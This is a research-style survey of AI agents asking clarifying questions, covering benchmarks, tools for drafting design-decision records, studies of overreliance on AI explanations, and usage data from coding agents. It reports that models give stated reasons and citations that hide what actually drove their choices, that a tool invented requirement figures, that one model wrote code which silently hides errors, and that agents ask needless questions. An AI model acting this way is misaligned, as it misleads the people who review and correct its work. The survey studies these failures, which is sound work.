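The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, the new deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other facts. The 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.141 if it knows all the other facts. An agent that rated each question separately, using only the records, would therefore see no reason to ask about the ride limit. Even an ideal planner might miss some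 relevant facts this way.

The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "Any other constraints?" gets no information. Before testing the agents, the researchers had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers built a second simulated operator that behaves more like the people and used it for the main tests. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) varies the answers in another way, by simulating three kinds of user.

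| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Mean loss of first plan | Mean loss when told all facts | Relevant facts learned | Control facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

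When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most of the loss comes from what they didn't find out. They learned relevant facts only slightly more often than control facts. On the 17 largest tasks with proven solutions, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the controls, about as well as it would have done by choosing its questions at random.

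The main score counts only the first plan, because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after at most two rejections. Scoring only final plans would have rewarded it for trial and error.

These results come from one run per task, and three of the four models are light "Flash" versions. Nobody has tested how well an experienced dispatcher would choose questions, so the 11-point gap between relevant and control facts may be better than it looks.

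GPT-6.1 Sol solved 62% of the tasks in the HiL-Bench ranking, but only 42% of its first plans in Ask2Decide were feasible. HiL-Bench allows three attempts, which explains some of the difference. Another reason is probably that some missing information is harder to notice. An agent that has to count "quick" pit stops can detect that the definition is missing, but nothing looks wrong when the records give a return time of 11:40. The missing wrench clearance in the bracket task is also hard to notice, because the solver runs and the part looks finished.

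### SWE-Clar: questioning a client before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and can question a simulated client with no limit. A second model checks each of the client's replies. After the questioning, the agent builds the software without further help.

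The researchers wanted to measure the agent's understanding of the client separately from the software it wrote. A test question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could reveal a requirement the agent had missed, so they copied the agent's state at the end of the questioning and started two separate runs. In one, the agent wrote the software, which had to pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answered questions about the requirements, with half marks for partly correct answers.

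| Model | Projects that passed every test | Score for understanding the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Models that scored higher on understanding also delivered more working projects (correlation 0.89). Much of the gap between the two columns arises because a project counts as working only if it passes every test. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements but fully completed 67% of the projects.

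Agents sometimes understood a requirement but failed to implement it. For 6–8% of requirements, each model gave a correct answer but wrote code that failed the tests. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that invalid historical data should cause an error, then wrote code that turned an invalid input into an empty list and reported nothing.

Li and colleagues also tested two models without a client and, separately, with complete requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of projects without a client, 49% after asking a client questions and 75% with complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% in the same conditions. Missing information therefore caused about half of each model's failures after asking questions, and implementation problems caused the rest.

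The benchmark set no limit on questions, but the agents stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They inferred many of the others from the files supplied with the job. In HiL-Bench, the rules make this impossible. More reasoning may not lead agents to ask more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions when Fang and colleagues let it think longer about ambiguous programming problems.

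### When an answer helps most

In most benchmarks, the agent decides when to ask, so its timing and the quality of its questions vary together. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* separates them by taking away the agent's ability to ask. A message with the missing information arrives by itself after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the task normally takes. The experiment covers 84 incomplete tasks and more than 6,000 runs. The "goal" is what the agent should deliver, and the "input" is which data it should use. These are the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

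| Task and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Using online tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Changing software: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Changing software: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

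In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% of the way through, learning it no longer helped. The goal affects every later step, and these tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so a wrong start uses up many of them.

The paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none. In the software tasks, an answer 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71% when the goal was missing and from 63% to 75% when an input was missing. The groups are small, which probably explains why some later answers seem to help more than earlier ones. But the software results suggest that a late question can be worthwhile if the agent can still revise its work.

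The same paper let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask questions in simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information was the goal, first questions this late would usually not have helped much.

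In a related comparison in SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13% when the models could keep questioning the client while they wrote code. This is surprising, because the agents could still have asked everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents lost track of which early assumptions the client had since corrected. The agents may also have put off important questions because they knew they could ask later. Under either explanation, the agents handled the extra freedom badly, and a more organised agent might benefit from it.

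These results are compatible with HiL-Bench, where agents found few gaps until they had looked around, because looking around commits an agent to very little. It can read the files, open the CAD model and run a rough simulation, then ask its questions before it builds anything that would be hard to change.

### What planted gaps can't test

HiL-Bench, Ask2Decide and SWE-Clar all find that agents do much worse when they have to ask for information than when they already have it, and that asking more questions doesn't make up for choosing them poorly. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.8, but Claude found only 35% of the gaps in the information, compared with 27% for GPT-5.4.

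The instructions in all three benchmarks tell the agent that someone is available and that it should ask, which makes asking easier than it often is in practice. The benchmarks therefore measure how well an agent asks when told to, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

These benchmarks also assume that a request makes sense once the missing details are filled in. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 8,000 questions that rest on a misconception. In one example, someone asks how to thicken frosting that slides off their cupcakes, but it slides because the cupcakes haven't cooled. An agent could ask about every missing detail of the frosting recipe and still not help. An engineer makes the same kind of mistake by asking for a stiffer bracket when the engine shakes because it is misaligned.

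The benchmarks' largest omission, a deliberate one, is preferences that nobody has formed yet. HiL-Bench rejects any gap that lacks a single exact answer. SWE-Clar left out design work that was hard to judge objectively. In Ask2Decide, the operator reads the answers from notes. Without a known answer, an automatic test has nothing to compare the agent's question with. If an agent in HiL-Bench showed the user a light bracket and a repairable one and asked which they preferred, the tool would reply "irrelevant question" and the agent's precision would fall, unless the annotators had planted that choice.

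In the conversations between clients and freelancers behind SWE-Clar, 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first message came up, on average, in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came later. Some of those clients probably knew what they wanted all along and hadn't mentioned it, but others may have worked it out only when they saw part of the product. SWE-Clar doesn't reproduce that kind of discovery, because its simulated client knows all the requirements from the start, and where a real client had changed their mind, the researchers kept only the final version.

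A benchmark could restore some of this by having the simulated client answer certain questions with "I don't know yet", and then scoring whether the agent shows the client two versions to compare or picks one without asking and records it as the client's choice.

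## Prototype systems that record and justify design choices

An engineer's answer helps the next engineer only if somebody writes down what the team decided and why. Suppose a shipyard must choose between casting the engine bracket and machining it from a solid block. Casting requires an $8,000 mould, plus $40 per bracket. Machining requires no mould but costs $240 per bracket. The shipyard wants 12 brackets, which would cost $8,480 to cast and $2,880 to machine, so the engineer chooses machining.

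Two years later, the shipyard orders 60 more. Casting would now save $4,000, but a new engineer who has only the drawing of the machined part can't tell that the choice to machine it depended on the size of the order.

### Three ways to write down one decision

Horst Rittel, who described wicked problems, published one of the first notations for design rationale with Werner Kunz in 1970. The main elements of their issue-based information system (IBIS) are issues, which are questions; positions, which are possible answers; and arguments, which support or oppose positions. In the bracket example, the issue is how to make the bracket, and the positions are casting and machining. The low price of each extra bracket is an argument for casting, and the price of the mould is an argument against it. An argument can raise a new issue, such as how many brackets the shipyard will eventually need. The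 resulting network records the discussion, including ideas that were abandoned.

The questions-options-criteria notation (QOC), which Allan MacLean and colleagues developed around 1990, leaves out the dead ends and keeps the reasoning that justifies the design:

| How should we make the bracket? | Low cost for 12 | Low cost per extra bracket | Fast delivery | Little wasted metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
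| Cast it | − | + | − | + |
| Machine it | + | − | + | − |

The marks show where the options conflict, but not how much each criterion matters, so the table alone doesn't explain why machining won.

Software teams more often use the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a text file of one or two pages that the team keeps with the code. For the bracket it might read:

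- Context: The shipyard needs 12 brackets within a month. A mould costs $8,000.
- Decision: We will machine the brackets from solid blocks.
- Status: Accepted.
- Consequences: We avoid the cost of a mould but waste more metal. Above 40 brackets, casting becomes cheaper.

If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard didn't want newcomers to have to accept or change an old decision blindly. His format has no separate section for rejected options, but some later templates add one.

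### Why engineers seldom kept such records

Writing down the reasons for a design choice interrupts the thinking that produces them. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes four extra tasks for a designer who uses QOC: separating ideas that came up together, classifying each one, naming it, and linking it to the others. The designer may never benefit from this work, because the reader may be someone who joins the project years later.

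Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (1997), had about 12 software designers try QOC on a safety device for a gas jet. In the 15-minute session, 31% of the designers' remarks were about the notation, such as whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion, and only 24% were about alternative designs. Those who gave feedback found QOC fairly easy to learn (5 out of 7), but rated their diagram 2.2 out of 7 for including the relevant options and criteria.

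Eight months later, none of the designers had used QOC again. Their managers hadn't encouraged them to continue, and fifteen minutes is too short to show how fast people would get with practice. Still, none of the seven who replied expected to use it in the future.

Even a finished record may not contain what the next designer needs. Sutcliffe and Ryan cite a 1996 study by Karsenty in which mechanical designers reused an earlier design and could consult a record of the reasons behind it. The designers found answers to 41% of their questions in the record. Many of the unanswered questions were about how the device worked.

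In *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (2008), by Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 60.5% of 81 software architects gave lack of time or budget as a reason for not documenting rationale. Only 9.9% said documenting it wasn't useful. While 69% often documented a design's benefits, only 36% often documented its weaknesses. About 63% said they documented their reasons completely, yet only 43% often recorded the options they had rejected, so some of them evidently didn't count a rejected option as part of the reason for a choice.

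Nygard's short format reduces the work of recording decisions. *One Size Fits All?* (2026) cites an industrial case study in which decision records improved team satisfaction and made people less dependent on individual memory. But according to *Context Matters* (2026), many open-source projects start a collection of records and soon abandon it.

*Lore* (2026) points out that separate files go out of date as the code changes. They also omit smaller decisions, such as why one function handles errors in a certain way. The paper proposes putting the reasons for each saved change in the message that the programmer attaches to it, so that the two stay together.

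Another way to save effort is to record less. In *The value of design rationale information* (2013), keeping only the items people had needed at least half of the time cut the record by about half. It is hard to say whether even a short record is worth the effort. *Design rationale* (2008) found this still uncertain after more than 30 years of research. Many of the projects in that research, if not most, had little or no testing.

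### Records that a language model drafts

A language model can do most of the writing in a decision record. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group of architects who already used AI to write these records but insisted that people should judge the reasons behind the decisions.

*GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) drafts decision records from meeting transcripts. It extracts the decisions along with their reasons and rejected options, then checks its list for duplicates and omissions. Before writing each record, it looks up related material on the web and in a library of other projects' records. In a trial with four student teams and one team of researchers, the drafts covered most of the decisions that experts had identified.

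In a draft decision record for a team designing an online shooting game, GADR wrote that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody in the meeting had mentioned either number. GADR had copied them from an unrelated project's record. Numbers in the context section of a decision record look like requirements, so a later engineer might pay for servers to meet them. Linking each sentence to the relevant passage in the meeting transcript would have exposed the mistake, because no passage contained these numbers.

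### Sdlicit: asking before anyone writes code

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) presents Sdlicit, a prototype that tries to get the reasons for design choices directly from the engineer. It turns a client's brief into a statement of work, then takes the engineer through each decision record one field at a time. If an entry is too thin, a component called the Socratic Solicitor asks a single question about a hidden assumption, a contradiction, a weak justification or an overlooked stakeholder. It never proposes a solution.

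Sdlicit uses the approved documents to generate numbered requirements and test scenarios in Gherkin, a format that both people and testing software can read. A scenario for the bracket might be: "Given an installed engine, when a mechanic puts a socket on any bolt, then the socket fits." Each scenario includes the number of the requirement it tests, and each decision record lists the requirements it serves. An engineer who changes a requirement can follow these links to the decisions and tests it affects. If the engineer doesn't list the requirements for a decision, Sdlicit infers them, so some links may be guesses.

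In the main test, Sdlicit wrote the documents for one time-tracking application. Krijgsman and colleagues report an average of 85.6 links between documents for Sdlicit (87.4 in their results table), compared with 15.8 for a single prompt. Neither output had broken links, because Sdlicit retries when a link fails and the researchers removed the broken links from the single prompt's output. Sdlicit took about 32 minutes per run, and the single prompt took about one minute.

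Sdlicit's higher link count mostly reflects a longer list of requirements. Its documents contained 47 different requirement numbers on average, compared with 7.5 for the single prompt, so Sdlicit had 1.9 links per requirement and the single prompt had 2.1. The count also doesn't measure whether the client wanted those requirements, since an invented requirement adds as many links as a real one.

Sdlicit's other headline result, a score of 0.974 for faithfulness to retrieved sources, comes from a separate test with 84 questions about international standards for software and usability. A language model split each answer into claims and judged how many the retrieved passages supported. The score without retrieval was 0.007, but there were then no passages to support any claim, so the comparison is weak evidence of which answers were true. A simpler retrieval method scored 0.979. None of the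 questions concerned what a client wanted, so the score doesn't measure whether a system gets a client's requirements right.

A third test comes closer to design intent. Krijgsman and colleagues took ten decisions from Semantic Kernel, an open-source Microsoft project, and gave Sdlicit only the original description of each problem. A language model compared the results with the team's own records and classified four of Sdlicit's decisions as matching the team's and the other six as different but justifiable. The alternatives that Sdlicit listed diverged from those the team had considered in eight cases and partly overlapped with them in two. So Sdlicit can produce a plausible justification for a decision the team never made, and a reader who had only Sdlicit's record would have trouble noticing that.

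The Socratic Solicitor, which questions the engineer, might have prevented this, but the researchers switched it off in every experiment because it needs a person to answer. The experiments therefore tested Sdlicit's document generator but not the part meant to capture intent. Researchers could test intent capture directly by asking engineers whether the finished records contain their own reasons. They could also have other engineers modify the design using only those records, and count how often the changes break something the first team cared about.

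### Whether reasons help people judge

An engineer who has to approve an agent's choice may also read the agent's reasons to decide whether the choice is right. Ideally, those reasons would help the engineer accept good advice and reject bad advice. The risk is overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, right or wrong.

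Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice the same year. They asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait, or click to see the advice. These extra steps reduced overreliance compared with explanations alone, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most. A design agent could do the same by having the engineer choose between casting and machining before it shows its recommendation. This would probably be worth the annoyance for a decision about an expensive mould, but not for one about a corner radius.

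Explanations can reduce overreliance without such obstacles if they make the AI's answer easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but they made a wrong answer easy to spot.

In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

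In a 2024 study by Kasra Ferdowsi and colleagues, 17 people used an AI assistant to write Python, some of them in an editor that continuously showed the values a program computed as it ran. Those who saw the values were less likely to accept wrong code or reject correct code. The study is small, but the result makes sense, because a programmer can compare a computed value with the expected one without trusting the assistant's account of the code. An engineer can check a design in the same way with a picture of a socket hitting metal.

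### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model generates an explanation of a design choice as it does any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. This process does not guarantee that the explanation describes the computation behind the choice.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it instead described carrying the one.

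A model's stated reasons for a choice can also leave out what influenced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Newer models that reason at length before answering also left things out of their written reasoning. In 2025, another Anthropic team added hints about the correct answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

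Planted hints may exaggerate the problem. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary questions, asking models whether one thing was larger than another and then the reverse. A model that answers yes both times, with a reason each time, must have invented at least one of the reasons. They found such contradictions in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The test misses invented reasons that don't lead to a contradiction, so the true rate of invented reasons could be higher. All these models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

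Citations have the same weakness. A cited document can support a statement even if the model never used it. For instance, the model may have generated the answer first and then searched for a source that supported it. Jonas Wallat and colleagues (2024) found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful in this sense. Krijgsman and colleagues acknowledge that Sdlicit's score of 0.974 doesn't account for this problem, since it measures only whether the passages support the answer.

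An agent's stated reason can support its recommendation even if it isn't why the agent made it. Suppose a shipyard needs 12 brackets, and an agent recommends machining because that option came first in its list, but cites the cost of a mould. Machining is cheaper for 12 brackets, so the shipyard loses nothing. If the shipyard later needs 60, moulding may be cheaper, but the agent may still recommend machining and give a different reason.

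### What an engineer can check

The engineer can test the agent's reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the agent recommends machining because the order is small, it should switch to casting when the order rises to 60 parts, but not when the engineer only rearranges the options. Neither test requires access to the model's internals.

Other checks don't depend on how the agent reached its choice. If the agent cites a requirement, software can confirm that the requirement exists, as Sdlicit does. A person still has to confirm that the requirement means what the agent says it means and that someone with the authority to set it did so. GADR's figure of 5,000 daily users would fail here, because no one with that authority set it.

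An engineer can easily redo a calculation if the record includes the inputs. For example, if a mould costs $8,000 and each cast bracket saves $200, casting becomes cheaper above 40 brackets. The engineer can then concentrate on whether the $8,000 comes from a foundry's quote or the agent's guess.

Rejected options need a check too, because an agent can make its choice look good by comparing it with a poor alternative. Suppose a foundry could sand-cast the brackets for $90 each, using a $1,000 pattern instead of the $8,000 mould. Twelve would cost $2,080 including the pattern, which is $800 less than machining. The agent calculated correctly but priced the wrong kind of casting. The record should therefore state which version of each rejected option the agent priced, so that someone who knows foundries can object.

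Assumptions are harder to check because the agent may not list them. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) uses a language model to compare a request with the finished code and list the choices that the request left open. For a login system, the list might show that the code protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method. The developer can change that entry to a stronger method, and the system rewrites only the code that depends on it. This avoids part of the problem with stated reasons, because anyone who reads the code can check whether it uses MD5 without knowing why the model chose it.

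On 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, the best version of AssumptionMiner had an F1 of 0.82. Under a stricter measure, which requires each entry to identify the same design decision as the reference list, the best score was 0.66. So a developer who confirms every entry may still miss an important assumption.

An assumption can also be an earlier decision. In a publishing system for the British government's website, one record describes storing every revision of a document in the application's own database. This makes sense only because of an earlier decision to keep data locally, which the record doesn't mention. If the team reversed that earlier decision, a search for records that mention it would miss this one.

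*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) tested whether language models can find such dependencies in 60 decision records. The records did not mention 16 of the 58 earlier decisions they clearly depended on. The open model Qwen3.8-27B found 95% of the dependencies when it reasoned first, but about four in ten of its suggestions were wrong. Two other language models supplied the reference answers, and a person who checked a sample mostly agreed with their classifications.

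An engineer could check the suggestions quickly, since there were fewer than two per record on average. But the benefit may be small in practice, because the researchers looked at 66 reversed decisions and found only two or three records that still depended on one. They searched for unmentioned dependencies in fewer than half of the cases, so they may have missed some.

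## Usage records of coding agents

In benchmarks, agents are usually told that someone is available to answer their questions. Usage records show how often agents ask in ordinary work, and how often people step in without being asked. Most of these records belong to the companies that sell the agents.

The most detailed analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers late 2025 to early 2026 and draws on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from agents that other developers have built on its models. To protect privacy, Claude read the sessions instead of the researchers and sorted them into categories, some of which the researchers merged or renamed.

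The analysis divides a session into turns. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could usually correct a wrong assumption within a minute. But by January the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn.

### Why the agent stops and why people interrupt it

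Anthropic took a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and had Claude group the reasons. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To obtain passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

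| Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The percentages for the reasons for stopping add up to 92%. They are presumably shares of the agent's pauses, not of all completed turns, since many turns end because the work is done.

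Only 13% of the pauses were to clarify a vague request, which is what most benchmarks test. Offering a choice was much more common. Two concrete options can help a user who has no preference yet, but the agent may be asking about something it could easily have decided itself. The categories don't distinguish major choices, such as between two database designs, from minor ones, such as between two file names.

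Some of the interruptions in the largest group probably happened because the agent did not ask a question it should have asked. If a user interrupts to say that the project depends on an old version of a library, the agent was working without a fact it needed. But the group also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes, which no question would have prevented.

People interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, depending on their experience. If 32% of interruptions supplied context or corrections at every level of experience, users interrupted for this reason in about 2% to 3% of turns. The share of turns with a missed question could be much higher, because users can also wait for the turn to end and put the correction in their next message. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions in which users made many corrections.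 Users also don't interrupt over gaps they haven't noticed, such as the missing wrench clearance.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex. Both findings come from 500,000 sessions, with margins of error below one percentage point.

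Anthropic suggests that the difference between complex and simple tasks reflects that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the result. In Plan Mode, Claude Code studies the project and proposes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything.

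A feature like this could produce the whole difference. Suppose an agent asks questions in 5% of turns in its normal mode and 20% in a planning mode, regardless of how hard the task is. If people use the planning mode for 10% of simple tasks and 60% of complex ones, the agent asks in 6.5% of turns on simple tasks and 14% on complex ones. It asks more than twice as often on complex tasks only because people use the planning mode more for them. Comparing simple and complex tasks within the same mode would help rule this out.

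Differences in features also make it hard to compare usage records across products. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start so that users can redirect it, and users can steer GPT-5.3-Codex while it works. A user who corrects a plan gives the agent information it might otherwise have had to ask for. One product might record the correction as an answer to a question and another as an interruption.

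The comparison between questions and interruptions is even weaker evidence of judgment, because an agent could do well on it by asking ten pointless questions for every useful one. To judge the questions, researchers would need to know whether each answer changed the work. They could estimate this by restarting a session at the question and giving a different answer, much as CONTRA does with short programs. Finding questions the agent should have asked but didn't is harder, because someone who knows the user's intent would have to review the finished work.

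Anthropic also has a stake in the result. It trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. The classifier was also a Claude model, so it may have classified another Claude model's needless question as a sensible clarification. Outside reviewers could check for this in sessions that users agreed to share.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

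By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

The two trends are consistent. A user who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens and has little need to interrupt, while a user who has turned approvals off has to stop the agent while it is working. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching and stepping in when necessary.

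That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may approve each action only because that is the default. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the analysis appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have worked differently from the start. The records also don't show whether users were watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

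For agents built by other developers, Anthropic could examine only individual actions, such as running a command or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Only 0.8% of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An agent that needed approval only for irreversible actions would stop about once in 125 actions, which seems a small burden for the protection it gives. But software work made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers can usually undo a change to their code, so an agent that ordered tooling or released drawings to a workshop would probably have to stop more often.

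### Who decides what

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. The study distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

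On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This fits the reasons for stopping, since an agent that offers a choice between approaches gives the user a planning decision. But the 70% is probably too high, because the model could easily miss a decision that nobody discussed. If an agent designed a bracket without wrench clearance and never mentioned it, the transcript might contain no sign of a decision.

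The study also rated how much users knew about the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's to about 12. Sessions succeeded more often when the user knew more. Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

The gap in actions between experts and novices is only limited evidence that an agent can do more without help when the user states the intent clearly. The model's expertise ratings depended partly on how precisely people gave directions and on whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so the finding is partly true by definition. Much of the gap also disappears after accounting for differences such as the kind of work and its value. Each step on the five-point scale then adds 9%, so an expert's prompt leads to about 41% more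 actions than a novice's, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

### Several agents at once

Johnston and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67% of users with business accounts and 64% of those with personal accounts never had more than one agent running at a time. At OpenAI, this was true of only 11% of staff, and 29% had five or more agents running at once.

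Wang and colleagues modelled several agents competing for one person's answers. This problem is already common at OpenAI but affects at most about a third of users elsewhere. Even a third may be too high, because the usage study counted each person's busiest moment and included overlaps of just over 30 seconds.

The top 1% of OpenAI staff had agents running for a combined 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. An agent that stops at 3 a.m. with a question probably has to wait until morning for an answer. People who work this way have a strong reason to settle important questions before they leave, or to let the agent continue on a stated assumption when the work is easy to undo.

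Johnston and colleagues describe users who monitor several agents and step in when one needs clarification, but their figures on parallel work count agents rather than questions, so they don't show which requests people answer first or approve without reading. Anthropic's figures on its own staff don't show how people divided their attention either. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that the agent needed less help.

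Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents. The Codex study can't show how common this is. The Next Web points out that every statistic in the study comes from OpenAI, which benefits from promoting the product.

The study also found that people tend to start with a large request and follow it with smaller ones. In a small sample of personal accounts, the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Some later requests may express needs that users noticed only when they saw the first result, though others may just be small follow-up jobs.

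### What developers tell their models to do

Both companies publish rules on when their models should ask the user questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that when a model is unsure what the user wants, it should give a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". A model that takes actions should be more cautious and try to avoid irreversible harm. If the user may have made a mistake, the model should normally ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

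For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks the user to confirm them all at once. OpenAI warns that requests to confirm trivial actions could lead people to approve everything automatically. This may be another reason experienced Claude Code users turn approvals off.

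These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to the rules on asking. The August update clarifies how models should handle false premises, the problem that XYBench tests.

In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They list asking more than necessary on simple agent tasks as a fault. They also tell Claude to respect standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping to the programming language they already use.

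The two sets of rules could lead to different choices about the bracket, which had a 30% chance of needing wrench clearance. Most likely, nobody needs the clearance, and it isn't obvious whether a 30% chance counts as genuine ambiguity. OpenAI's rule gives a clearer reason to ask before the workshop cuts any metal, because it refers directly to the consequences of a misunderstanding. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid severe or irreversible harm, but a bracket that needs rework is a much smaller problem.

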